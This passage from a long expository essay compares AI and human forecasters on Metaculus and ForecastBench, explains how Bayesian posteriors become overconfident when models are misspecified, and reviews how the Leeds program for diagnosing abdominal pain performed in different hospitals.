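| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | Includes zero (p = 0.935) |

A score of −20.03 means that the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability 18% lower, in relative terms, than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 means a probability about 0.3% lower. The newest results in the series are in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The change since 2025 is too large to be luck, though the change since spring could be.

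This comparison is fairer than most. The professionals had three days for each question in spring and could discuss it among themselves, while the bots had an hour and a half and couldn't see the professionals' forecasts. Metaculus also chose the bot team by its results on a separate set of questions, which helps to rule out luck. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes how a system can top the leaderboard half the time by betting on one side winning an election and making all its other forecasts fit that guess. A bot that got lucky this way on the first set of questions wouldn't usually do so again on the second.

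The team score overstates how well any single bot forecasts, though. The best individual bot of spring 2026 scored −4.51 against the professionals. Nine of the ten professionals beat every individual bot that season, and four of the ten did so in summer. Adding more bots to the team doesn't help either, since a team of all 274 summer entrants scored −12.08.

In the Metaculus Cup, an open contest of about fifty questions, people and bots compete individually. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026) reports that an AI system from the company Preseen came third in the spring Cup. De Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that by late August AI agents held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup. Rankings like these depend on who else enters. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that one of Metaculus's own simple bots placed 33rd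 of 1,130 entrants in the spring Cup, but also 33rd of the 54 who answered more than three quarters of the questions.

### Objections to the results

The superforecasters on ForecastBench made their forecasts in July 2024, while the AI systems they are compared with have kept improving. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, criticizes this comparison in *Not So Fast* (2026). It adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although discussion and updating are a large part of how they normally work.

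The benchmark deals with the gap in time by scoring each market question relative to the market. On the 57 market questions that have resolved, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.083, 0.017 better than the market's 0.100. Cassi's system beat the market by 0.022 on its own, later questions. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether the superforecasters had an easier mix of questions and found that correcting for the mix barely changed their lead. The comparison still assumes that the markets of 2026 are as easy to beat as those of 2024. The professionals in the Metaculus tournaments better address Good Judgment's objections, since they are current and talk to one another. In July, before the spring results came out, Good Judgment cited these professionals' large lead over the bots.

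The institute planned a fresh round of superforecaster predictions for fall 2026. No results from it seem to have appeared by early December.

A second complaint is that ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price from ten days before the forecast is due, so a system can score well by repeating it. One older model's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices in its prompt. Dominus calculated that submitting the price unchanged would earn 70.9 points on the benchmark. The institute's own test models averaged about 68 with the price and 51.5 without it, so they would have scored higher by copying it exactly. Of 527 entries, 442 were significantly worse than the market.

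Superforecasters also saw the market prices. They scored 75.6 and Cassi's system scored 76.6, both well above the copying score. With 527 entries, a few will beat the market by luck, and neither lead is statistically significant after correcting for this. Dominus argues that the correction is unnecessary because other people had singled out these two beforehand. That is reasonable for the superforecasters but less convincing for Cassi, which the institute singled out because it led the same leaderboard.

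Some evidence suggests that AI forecasters can do without market prices. Alur and colleagues blocked their system from the main prediction-market sites, and it got a Brier score of 0.085 on ForecastBench's market questions, against 0.096 for the market price (lower is better). On a harder set of questions from busier markets, covering politics, economics and technology, the system scored 0.126 and the market 0.111. Combining the two forecasts did better than either alone. The scores obtained without market prices are the relevant ones for a department whose question no market covers.

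Those two tests were backtests, in which the system forecasts events that have already happened while the researchers try to hide the outcome. Backtests are quick, but the answer can leak in several ways. Search engines often get dates wrong, and even results with correct dates can hint at later events. Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" among pages from before December 2018 and got prominent results about its virology institute. Some answers can also be inferred from the fact that the question has already been resolved. If someone in 2025 tests a system on whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100, the answer must be no, because a yes couldn't have been known before 2026. At least 10% of the questions in one dataset were trivial for this sort of reason.

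Researchers can filter the search results, as *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) does by removing snippets that contain later information. But filters miss some leaks. Alur and colleagues estimated that 1.65% of their search results leaked later information, and their automatic checker caught 16 of the 25 leaks in a hand-checked sample of 502. The current ForecastBench and Metaculus comparisons avoid the problem because the forecasts come in before anyone knows the outcome. A buyer should ask a vendor for results from forecasts made this way.

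Good Judgment's remaining complaint, and the hardest to answer, is about the questions. "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" counts as a market question, but a climate database can largely answer it. Half of the market questions have prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%. Good Judgment's clients bring it new geopolitical situations and problems with little data. It says language models haven't matched its forecasters in its own small sample of this work. It has a commercial interest in that claim, but neither competition tests it. In both, someone has already chosen the questions and decided how to resolve them, which is much of the work in an open-ended setting.

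When a question has clear criteria, plenty of news coverage and an answer due within months, people are no longer much more accurate than a small team of good bots, so the choice can depend on cost and speed. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) estimates that a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. The case for people is stronger when the question is unusual, or when the department can afford only one system and has no record of its performance.

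### Conditional and causal questions

Decisions usually depend on conditional questions, which ask how likely an outcome is if we take a particular action. According to Alexander, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI forecasters on such questions in about late 2025, and they did significantly worse than on ordinary ones. Experts Alexander spoke to in November 2026 expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters. The institute is working on a better measurement.

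One way to go wrong is to forecast each branch separately and get answers that don't fit together. For any event A and condition B, the probabilities must satisfy

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios* explains that the company forecasts both branches of a conditional question in one run to keep them consistent. Consistent forecasts can still be inaccurate, and checking them is slow because only one branch ever happens.

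A correct conditional forecast can also be the wrong basis for a decision. Suppose the department wants to know whether closing schools will keep its hospitals from overflowing. Three seasons in ten are severe. Officials close schools in 80% of severe seasons and 10% of mild ones, and the chance of overflow is as follows:

| | Schools closed | Schools open |
|---|---|---|
| Severe season | 50% | 70% |
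| Mild season | 2% | 4% |

Closing schools helps in both kinds of season. But someone who asks "if schools close, will hospitals overflow?" should get the answer 39%, against 10% if schools stay open. Officials mostly close schools when the season is already bad, so a closure is a sign of trouble. To get the causal answer, the department has to hold the mix of seasons fixed:

P(overflow if we close schools) = 0.3 × 0.50 + 0.7 × 0.02 = 16%

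P(overflow if we keep them open) = 0.3 × 0.70 + 0.7 × 0.04 = 24%

The forecaster therefore needs a conditional forecast for every combination of the variables that affect both the decision and the outcome. Ten yes-or-no variables make 1,024 combinations, which is too many to ask of a person, but an AI forecaster could work through them at modest cost. Alexander knows of at least one company that tries something similar, but of no studies of how well it works. The method also fails if the forecaster leaves out one of these variables, and in an open-ended setting nobody can be sure that all of them are included.

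Researchers can't rerun the real world to see what would have happened if schools had stayed open. The Forecasting Research Institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can reload a saved position, change one thing and see what follows. This will test whether AI forecasters can tell conditional questions from causal ones. It will be a weaker test of how they handle missing variables, because the game has a fixed set of rules.

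### Forecasts of AI progress

Good forecasters have made some of their most conspicuous mistakes about AI itself. In 2022, 169 superforecasters and subject experts took part in a tournament on threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports on the questions that have since resolved. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%, but AI systems did so in July 2025. For three other AI tests, superforecasters gave probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the scores that systems later achieved.

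Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Problem that year at 5%. The Millennium Problems are seven famous math problems, each with a million-dollar prize. AI had solved one by November, and Alexander cites this forecast as an example of how forecasters keep underestimating the speed of AI progress.

The historical base rate is close to the forecasters' 5%, although they may have reached that figure some other way. Mathematicians solved one of the seven prize problems in the 25 years after the prize was created in 2000, a rate of 4% a year. But they worked without capable AI in those years, so relying on that rate is another case of distribution shift, this time affecting the forecaster's base rate instead of a fitted parameter.

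A forecaster can allow for the shift by giving it a probability. If there is a 30% chance that the old rate no longer applies, and the chance of a solution in that case is 50%, then

0.7 × 4% + 0.3 × 50% = 17.8%

Most of that comes from the second term, so the forecast depends mainly on two guesses that no past record can supply.

AI forecasters also favor the status quo, partly by design. The prompt for Metaculus's bots includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because "the world changes slowly most of the time". This advice is sound on average, as 67% of the yes-or-no questions in the spring tournament resolved no. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other continuing the current trend. The advice fails on the minority of questions where the pace of change has shifted, and people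 and AI forecasters are likely to make the same mistake on those questions.

Extrapolating the trend doesn't always produce an accurate forecast either. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers year-ahead forecasts from 421 people, most with some background in AI. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Many had assumed that revenue would double or triple, as it had before, but it grew nearly fivefold.

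Other forecasts by the same people were good. They expected a score of 40% on a very hard mathematics benchmark, and the best system got 40.7%. They were slightly too optimistic about a programming test, and they overestimated how many Americans would call technology the country's most important problem. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* graded the predictions that AI experts made about 32 milestones in a 2016 survey, and judged them "just right" overall. Forecasters can also overestimate technological progress, as both groups in the 2022 tournament did for cheap green hydrogen and for capturing carbon dioxide from the air.

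The 2.3% and 5% forecasts may be only weak evidence against the forecasters. Someone who makes 100 well-calibrated forecasts of 5% should expect about five of the events to happen, and people will remember those five. A list of failed forecasts proves little about calibration if its compiler went looking for failures.

The four AI questions from 2022 are harder to dismiss, because the report gives them all together. If they were independent, the chance of all four outcomes would be 0.023 × 0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201, or about 1 in 32,000. But they aren't independent, since faster progress in AI would make all four more likely. If they were perfectly correlated, the chance could be as high as 2.3%, the probability of the least likely outcome. By these figures, the evidence against the superforecasters is somewhere between strong and overwhelming, but all four errors may come from a single mistake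 about the speed of AI progress.

Testing whether forecasters are well calibrated requires all the forecasts they made at about the same probability, including the unremarkable ones. With 100 independent questions at 5%, a well-calibrated forecaster would see about five events, give or take two. A forecaster whose 5% events happen 10% of the time would see about ten, give or take three, so 100 questions would barely distinguish the two. Nobody has that many independent questions about AI progress, so a planner who would lose a great deal from a surprise should also work out what the forecast would be if the past rate no longer held, and prepare for both figures.

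## Working out what a wrong model does to the answer

A planner who doubts that the past rate still holds can prepare for two figures. A fitted model cannot represent that doubt, because Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the parameter values the model contains. If none of them is right, the posterior usually narrows around a wrong value as more data arrive. The harm this does depends on how the answer is used.

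### Where the posterior settles

The posterior settles on the parameter value whose predictions are closest to the truth, as measured by KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler). If g is the true distribution of the data and f(x; θ) is the model's distribution when its parameter is θ, then

KL(g, f_θ) = ∫ g(x) log [g(x) / f(x; θ)] dx

This is the average log score that a forecaster loses by using f when g is true. It is zero only when the two distributions are the same.

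KL divergence comes in because Bayes' rule multiplies likelihoods, and the logarithm of a likelihood is a log score. With n independent observations, the odds between two parameter values are

log posterior odds of θ₁ to θ₂ = log prior odds + Σ log [f(xᵢ; θ₁) / f(xᵢ; θ₂)]

On average, each term in the sum equals KL(g, f_θ₂) − KL(g, f_θ₁). The sum therefore grows in proportion to n, while the prior contributes a fixed amount. If θ₁ is even slightly closer to the truth, its posterior probability eventually exceeds that of θ₂.

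Suppose a coin is fair, but the model allows only two probabilities of heads, 42% and 60%. The KL divergence is 0.0130 for the first and 0.0204 for the second, a difference of 0.0074 per flip. After 1,000 flips the log odds average 7.4 in favour of 42%, or odds of about 1,700 to 1. After 10,000 flips they average 74, although neither value is right.

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that under certain conditions the posterior ends up confined to the parameter values whose distributions are closest to the true one in KL divergence. If there is more than one such value, the posterior may never settle. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, worked out the posterior's shape when there is a single closest value, θ*. If the model is smooth enough and the prior puts some probability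 near θ*, the posterior approaches a normal distribution centred on the maximum likelihood estimate, the parameter value that makes the observed data most probable. Brunel (2026), in *Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors*, proved a version without the smoothness conditions for models in which the logarithms of the prior and likelihood are concave, meaning that they never curve upwards.

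Kleijn and van der Vaart's earlier paper, *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006), found that even in flexible models with infinitely many parameters, the posterior concentrates on the available distributions closest to the truth. Flexibility helps only if it lets the prior include the truth or something close to it.

In *Inference in the presence of model-form uncertainties*, White, Bandy and Portone (2025) fitted a straight line to 15, 50 and then 250 noisy data points generated from a sine curve. The 95% band for the line became narrower each time, although no straight line can follow the curve. The same would happen to the health department's single-peaked flu model with each new season of data.

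### Why the stated uncertainty is wrong

Even when the posterior has the right centre, it may have the wrong width. Two quantities determine how wide it should be. The first, V, is the curvature of the average log-likelihood at θ*, or how sharply the fit worsens as the parameter moves away from its best value. The second, J, is the variance of the slope of the log-likelihood at θ* from one observation to the next, and it reflects how noisy the data really are. For a single parameter and a large sample:

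variance of the posterior ≈ 1 / (nV)

variance of the estimate from one dataset to another ≈ J / (nV²)

With several parameters, V and J are matrices and the second formula becomes V⁻¹JV⁻¹/n. Statisticians call this the sandwich variance, because J sits between two copies of V⁻¹. The two variances agree if the model is right, because J then equals V, but they generally differ if it is wrong, and the posterior uses only the first.

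Kleijn and van der Vaart illustrate the mismatch with a normal model that assumes a standard deviation of 1 and estimates only the mean, θ. Suppose the true standard deviation is 2. The log-likelihood of one observation x is −(x − θ)²/2 plus a constant. Its slope, x − θ, has a variance of 4, so J = 4. Its curvature is always 1, so V = 1. With a flat prior, the posterior variance is 1/n and the sandwich variance is 4/n.

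The 95% interval therefore extends 1.96/√n on each side of the sample mean. But the sample mean varies with a standard deviation of 2/√n, so the interval extends only 0.98 of these standard deviations each way. A normal variable falls within that distance of its mean 67% of the time.

| Observations | Stated 95% interval | Actual standard deviation of the estimate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | ± 0.392 | 0.400 | 67% |
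| 100 | ± 0.196 | 0.200 | 67% |
| 10,000 | ± 0.0196 | 0.0200 | 67% |

More data shrinks the interval and the error at the same rate, so the coverage never improves. The model's 95% interval for the next observation also contains it 67% of the time, for the same reason. The estimated mean is right on average at every sample size, so the wrong model does no harm to someone who needs only that figure.

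The interval can be too wide or too narrow. If the true standard deviation were 0.5, it would contain the mean more than 99.9% of the time, and if it were 10, about 16% of the time. *Misspecified Bernstein-Von Mises theorem for hierarchical models* (2023) notes that in models with several parameters, posterior variances can be larger than, equal to or smaller than the sandwich variances. When the posterior is too narrow, a better estimator wouldn't close the gap between the two variances. Bochkina's review *Bernstein–von Mises theorem and misspecified models* (2022) explains that for regular models, the sandwich variance is the lowest an unbiased estimator can achieve when nobody knows the true model.

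This fault is easy to fix, because the modeller can estimate the standard deviation as well as the mean. Other causes of the same shortfall are harder to spot. Suppose the standard deviation really is 1, but a reporting error enters every observation four times. The n records then contain only n/4 separate observations, so the sample mean has a variance of 4/n and coverage is again 67%. An analyst who calculated J record by record would get 1 and see nothing wrong. The sandwich formula helps only if the analyst first groups the copies of each observation.

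### Two wrong models and a fair coin

Choosing between wrong models can go much further astray than estimating a parameter within one. Yang and Zhu (2018), in *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, use a fair coin and two models, one giving heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. The models are equally far from the truth, in opposite directions. If they start with equal probabilities, the posterior odds are

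odds of the 0.6 model to the 0.4 model = (0.6 / 0.4)^(heads − tails)

Suppose 1,000 flips produce 516 heads and 484 tails. The difference is 32, so the odds are 1.5³², or about 430,000, to 1 in favour of the 0.6 model. Yet a fair coin lands at least 16 heads away from 500 about a third of the time. With 484 heads, the odds would have been the same in favour of the other model.

The forecast also gets worse. Before the first flip, averaging the two models gives heads a probability of 50%, which is exactly right. After 1,000 flips, the posterior predictive distribution gives it 60%. (Stacking, which weights models by how well their mixture predicts, would keep the weights much more even.)

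More flips make such false certainty more common. With 1,000 flips, both models keep a probability between 1% and 99% only if the number of heads is between 495 and 505, which happens 27% of the time. Yang and Zhu calculate that this falls to 9% with 10,000 flips and 0.9% with a million. It falls because the odds between the models depend on the difference between the numbers of heads and tails, which typically grows as √n even as the share of heads approaches one half. Berk's set of closest values also has two members here. If someone kept flipping the coin forever, the posterior would swing repeatedly between near-certainty in one model and near-certainty in the other.

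The problem also occurs when one model is slightly closer to the truth. With models of 0.42 and 0.6, the log odds after 1,000 flips of a fair coin favour the closer model by 7.4 on average, with a standard deviation of 11.5. Yang and Zhu find that the worse model gets a probability above 99% in 14.8% of datasets. The chance of this is above 1% for every sample size from 36 to 11,611 flips. They write that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". The problem doesn't occur when both models err in the same direction. Between 0.4 and 0.42, for example, every excess of heads favours 0.42, so the closer model wins easily.

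Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove more generally that when two fixed wrong models are nearly tied, the posterior probability of the first approaches either 0 or 1 as data accumulate, and that which one it approaches depends partly on chance. *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (2020) shows that, in practice, an analysis can assign one model a probability near 1 and then, on a slightly different dataset, assign a similarly high probability to another.

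Some similar cases do less damage. Yang and Zhu describe a fair weighing balance with two models, one in which it reads too low by some unknown amount and one in which it reads too high. As data accumulate, the best-fitting error approaches zero in both models, so their predictions converge. If the assumed measurement noise is right, one model or the other gets more than 99% of the posterior probability in 2% of datasets. If the assumed standard deviation is 1 when the true value is 2, as in the interval example, that happens in about 24% of datasets. Unlike in the coin example, this percentage doesn't keep rising with more data. Anyone who checks the winning model's estimated error will also see that it is close to zero.

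Adding the true model removes the coin paradox. With 516 heads, a third model that gives heads a probability of 0.5 beats the 0.6 model by about 1.1 million to 1. The more usual approach, letting the probability of heads take any value, also removes the paradox and gives a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 55%. Both repairs are obvious for a coin because it is easy to see what the two models leave out.

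### Overconfident evolutionary trees

Yang and Zhu were trying to explain why phylogenetics, the study of how species are related, has long produced implausibly high probabilities. Biologists compare DNA sequences from living species to calculate the posterior probability of each possible family tree. The first such calculation, for five species of great apes, used only 739 positions in the DNA and gave one tree a probability of 0.9999. Probabilities of 100% are now so common that biologists often print only the lower ones. Some of these near-certain results must be wrong, because the same data can strongly support conflicting trees when biologists change their assumptions about how DNA evolves.

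Each candidate in such an analysis combines a tree with a simplified account of how DNA changes. That account is wrong whichever tree is right, so all the candidates are misspecified, as with the two coin models. The candidate with the correct tree should be the closest to the truth, but perhaps not by much.

To test this, Yang and Zhu simulated DNA from four species. Some positions in the DNA changed faster than others, but the model they used for the analysis assumed that all positions changed at the same rate. The true tree was only slightly less wrong than its two rivals:

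| Positions in the DNA | True tree gets less than 1% | A wrong tree gets more than 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 8.3% of datasets | 3.8% of datasets |
| 10,000 | 25.0% | 16.6% |

Increasing the data tenfold made confident mistakes about four times as common. The true tree would have the most support with unlimited data, but wrong trees still get too much support even with somewhat more than 100,000 positions.

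A rival explanation is that neighbouring positions may evolve together, so a model that treats them as independent would count the same evidence several times. Yang and Zhu object that this should be worst in protein-coding genes, where positions constrain one another, but the most extreme probabilities come from non-coding DNA. The simulations show that wrong assumptions about DNA can produce this overconfidence on their own. They can't show how much of the overconfidence in published trees comes from that source, and Yang and Zhu say only that it "may be a major factor".

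A biologist could add the equivalent of the fair-coin model, a "star" tree in which all the species split at once. But such a tree may be biologically implausible, and the answer then depends heavily on its prior probability. In an open-ended setting, the analyst may not know which model to add.

### What the closest model can still predict

A wrong model can be good enough for one purpose and useless for another. Suppose the average wait in an emergency department, in minutes, equals the square of the number of patients per nurse. A health department fits a straight line to data from hospitals spread evenly between one and three patients per nurse. The closest line is

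wait = 4 × patients per nurse − 3.67

Within that range, the line gets the overall average exactly right and is never off by more than 0.67 minutes. But for a hospital with five patients per nurse, it predicts a wait of 16 minutes when the actual wait is 25. If that hospital hires enough nurses to have four patients each, the wait falls by 9 minutes, while the line predicts a fall of 4.

If the data had come from hospitals with three to five patients per nurse, the slope of the closest line would have been 8 instead of 4. Buja and colleagues point out in *Models as Approximations* that when any regression model is wrong, its slope depends on which cases are in the data. The slope here therefore describes a particular set of hospitals rather than staffing in general. The line can still be useful for forecasting outcomes at similar hospitals, but it may be a poor guide to the effect of changing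 the staffing level.

A model can predict well and still give a misleading parameter value. If an epidemic model ignores late reporting, the closest value of its parameter for how easily the disease spreads may partly make up for the missing cases, and a planner would be wrong to take it as the real rate of spread. *True and Pseudo-True Parameters* (2026) examines when one can treat the closest value as the true one. The priors that lead to this conclusion must treat the misspecification as negligible at the outset, and as small as possible even after the data have shown that the model is badly wrong. The paper calls the result fragile.

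For the same reason, correcting the width of an interval doesn't make its centre meaningful. Freedman's *On the So-Called "Huber Sandwich Estimator" and "Robust Standard Errors"*, in a collection edited by Collier, Sekhon and Stark (2012), argues that the sandwich variance adds little when the model is nearly right. When the model is badly wrong, the fitted parameter may mean little, even with an accurate standard error. King and Roberts (2015), in *How Robust Standard Errors Expose Methodological Problems They Do Not Fix*, treat a large gap between the ordinary and corrected variances as a sign of other problems in the model. They write that assuming such a model is otherwise unbiased "requires considerable optimism". The interval example avoids this problem because the closest value of the mean is the true mean.

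One method for models based on computer simulations trains a neural network on simulated data to produce posteriors. If the real data look unlike anything in the simulations, the network has to extrapolate, and its answer may be a poor approximation even to the wrong model's own posterior. Ward, Cannon and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, tested the ordinary version of this method on tasks with realistic errors deliberately added and found that it gave misleading and erratic results.

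### Why a few outliers matter so much

The model closest to the true distribution in KL divergence can fit rare observations at the expense of common ones, because the log score's penalty for an improbable observation has no upper limit. Under a normal model, the penalty includes a term proportional to the squared distance from the mean. An observation ten standard deviations from the mean adds as much to that term as 100 observations one standard deviation away.

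Jewson, Smith and Holmes (2018), in *Principles of Bayesian Inference using General Divergence Criteria*, fitted a normal model to 1,000 simulated points. They drew 99% of the points from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and 1% from one with mean 5 and standard deviation 5. The closest normal distribution in KL divergence has the same mean and variance as the mixture:

mean = 0.01 × 5 = 0.05

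variance = 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (5² + 5²) − 0.05² = 1.49

The standard deviation is therefore 1.22, and the rare 1% supplies about a third of the variance. The fitted model is too wide for ordinary observations, since its 95% interval contains 98% of them. It is also far too narrow for the extremes. Values above 5 occur about once in 200 observations, but the model gives them a probability of about 1 in 40,000. A hospital using this model would plan for too much variation in ordinary weeks and too few surges.

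A normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 would describe 99% of the data perfectly, but its average log score is 0.046 worse than that of the closest normal distribution. Over 1,000 observations, this difference typically produces odds of about 10²⁰ to 1 in favor of the closest normal distribution.

Jewson and colleagues argue that this is often the wrong priority for a decision. They prefer total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. If a model's distribution is within ε of the true one, and payoffs range from 0 to 1, then acting on the model lowers the average payoff by at most 2ε. In this example, the standard normal distribution is within 0.01 of the truth, so using it would lower the average payoff by at most 0.02.

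That bound is reassuring only if the payoff is limited to a sensible range. When a rare surge could kill many people, 0.02 on a scale that includes the worst outcome may be far too much. Jewson and colleagues accept that KL divergence is suitable when tails matter a lot or when the modeller trusts the model's tails. It also makes the most efficient use of a small sample. But people find it hardest to assign probabilities to rare events, so a KL fit often depends most on the part of the model they know least about.

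### The defence of Bayes' rule

It isn't clear what a posterior means when the model is wrong. A 90% probability that a parameter lies in some range is hard to interpret if no value of the parameter is true. Goldstein wrote in 1981 that "there is no obvious meaning for Bayesian analysis in this case".

Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, answer by changing what the probabilities are about. The prior and posterior now describe beliefs about which parameter value is closest to the truth in KL divergence, and such a value can exist even if the model is wrong. To update these beliefs, they choose the distribution q(θ) that minimises

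average of −log f(data; θ) under q + KL(q, prior)

The first part penalises a poor fit to the data, and the second penalises moving away from the prior. The solution is the ordinary posterior from Bayes' rule. If another loss l(θ, data) replaces the negative log-likelihood, the solution becomes proportional to prior × exp(−l), and computing it doesn't require a complete model of the data.

KL divergence is used to measure distance from the prior because the update must be coherent, meaning that someone who updates on half of the data and then on the other half must reach the same posterior as someone who uses all the data at once. Without coherence, two analysts with the same prior and data could disagree merely because one of them had updated halfway through.

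But coherence doesn't make the answer accurate. Suppose the first 500 coin flips include 262 heads and the next 500 include 254. The first half gives odds of 1.5²⁴, or about 16,800 to 1, in favour of the 0.6 model, and the second half multiplies them by 1.5⁸, or about 26. The result is coherent, because updating on all 1,000 flips together gives the same odds of about 430,000 to 1, but those odds are absurd for a coin that landed heads only 516 times.

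Interpreting the posterior as beliefs about which model is closest to the truth does not improve its calibration. It still gives odds of 430,000 to 1 that 0.6 is closer than 0.4, when they are equally close. With models of 0.42 and 0.6, it puts more than 99% probability on the model farther from the truth in about one dataset in seven.

Yang and Zhu argue that extreme sensitivity to the assumed model is undesirable in a method of inference, even if the user is at fault for leaving out the true model and Bayes' rule correctly summarised the evidence given the models supplied. Blaming the user is even less convincing in an open-ended setting, because nobody can list every model that should be included.

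Jewson says that the posterior remains valid if one agrees that the quantity being minimised is a suitable measure of a posterior's quality. Someone who mainly needs reliable intervals has reason to disagree, because that quantity doesn't include coverage. Coherence also doesn't determine how much weight the data should get. In the interval example, a fractional posterior that raises the likelihood to the power ¼ is, like Bayes' rule, unaffected by the order in which the data arrive, and its 95% intervals contain the true mean 95% of the time.

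## Testing the inputs and the move to a new setting

A model with the right structure can still give wrong probabilities if someone gives it wrong numbers or moves it to a place where the numbers no longer hold. Both happened to a program for diagnosing abdominal pain. In its first hospital, in Leeds, it was right much more often than senior doctors, but by 1989 it was doing worse than clinicians in Scotland.

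### The Leeds program in its own hospital

Around 1970, Tim de Dombal's group at the University of Leeds built the program to help surgeons with acute abdominal pain, which is hard to diagnose and sometimes needs an urgent operation. A doctor recorded the patient's history and examination, and the program divided the probability among seven diagnoses. Two of these cover most patients: appendicitis, and "non-specific" pain, for which doctors find no cause that needs surgery. For each disease D, the program calculated

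P(D | findings) ∝ P(D) × P(finding 1 | D) × P(finding 2 | D) × …

and then rescaled the results to add up to 100%. The formula treats the findings as independent among patients with the same disease.

The numbers came from the records of real patients. According to Hasman in *Computer-Aided Diagnosis of Abdominal Pain*, the group checked whether different doctors interpreted each symptom and sign in the same way, dropped those they interpreted differently, and wrote precise definitions for the rest.

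During 1971 the group tested the program on 304 patients in one surgical unit. For each patient, they entered what the registrar, a mid-grade doctor, had found on first seeing the patient, and they hid the program's results from the treating doctors. The program's most probable diagnosis was right in 279 cases, or 91.8%. The most senior clinician to see each patient was right in 242, or 79.6%, despite often seeing the patient hours later, when the signs were clearer. With 304 cases, the margin of error on the program's figure is about three percentage points, so chance can't explain much of the gap.

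Most of the program's advantage came from telling appendicitis apart from non-specific pain. The senior clinicians diagnosed appendicitis in 27 patients who had only non-specific pain, and the program made this mistake in six. It recognised 84 of the 85 patients who had appendicitis.

Surveys of patients are slow, and several researchers at the time thought that experts could estimate the probabilities. Leaper and other members of the group tested this in 1972 by running the program on clinicians' estimates instead of patient data. According to Hasman, its performance fell significantly, and the group concluded that it still needed large surveys. Both versions used the same formula, so the inputs caused the drop. The BARD experiments could not have revealed this problem, because their puzzles supplied the correct probabilities.

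### What happened elsewhere

In *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain* (1986), Adams, Chan and colleagues, including de Dombal, took the program to eight English hospitals. It now compared each new patient with 6,000 earlier ones from 13 countries. In *How Accurate is Computer-Aided Diagnosis?* (1989), Sutton tested the program at three Scottish hospitals.

| Test | Cases | Program | Doctors |
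|---|---|---|---|
| Leeds, 1971 | 304 | 91.8% | 79.6% (most senior to see the patient) |
| Eight English hospitals, 1986 report | 5,739 for the program, 16,737 for the doctors | 68.2% | 45.6% before the program arrived, 65.3% after (first to see the patient) |
| Three Scottish hospitals, 1989 report | 6,962 | 48% to 59% | 65% |

Sutton also tested an amended version, which was right 56% to 62% of the time, and concluded that programs based on Bayes' rule had "no useful role" in diagnosing acute abdominal pain.

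Adams and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion, because they were mainly interested in how the doctors' performance changed. The first doctor's accuracy rose by almost 20 percentage points. Among patients with appendicitis, the share whose appendix had burst before surgery fell from 23.7% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell, from 1.20% to 0.92%, but a change of that size could easily be due to chance.

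Much of the improvement came from the structured form for recording symptoms rather than from the program's probabilities. At four of the hospitals, some doctors used the form without the computer, and their accuracy rose from 45.7% to 56.7%. Doctors who had both reached 64.8%, so the form accounts for 11 of the 19 percentage points gained and adding the computer accounts for about 8. Sutton's review of the field, *Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (1989), also credits the forms, and to a lesser extent the feedback doctors got on their past cases, and recommends that future work concentrate on those.

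Results from Leeds are consistent with this. In a trial of 552 patients that closed in August 1972, the share of appendices that burst before surgery fell from 36% to 4%, then rose back towards its old level after the trial ended. A hospital might get a good part of these benefits from a well-designed paper form, as long as someone keeps making doctors fill it in.

### Why the accuracy fell

Part of the fall reflects who recorded the findings. Adams and colleagues point out that the original study involved registrars, while theirs involved more junior doctors. Inexperience lowers the doctors' own score and probably the program's too, because a sign the doctor misses is never entered into the computer. Hasman adds that doctors in different hospitals used the same terms differently. This makes the likelihoods wrong even if the disease looks the same everywhere, and Hasman warns that using the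 program under these conditions may be dangerous.

The patients also differed. In 1971 the program diagnosed people whom other doctors had already admitted to a surgical ward, after sending many others home. The 1986 trial included everyone who came to the hospital with abdominal pain. In the first group 28% of patients had appendicitis, while in the second surgeons removed an inflamed appendix from only about 13%. Non-specific pain accounted for 49% of cases in 1971. At the three large hospitals for which Adams and colleagues give figures, it accounted for 56%, 64% and 69% while the program was in use.

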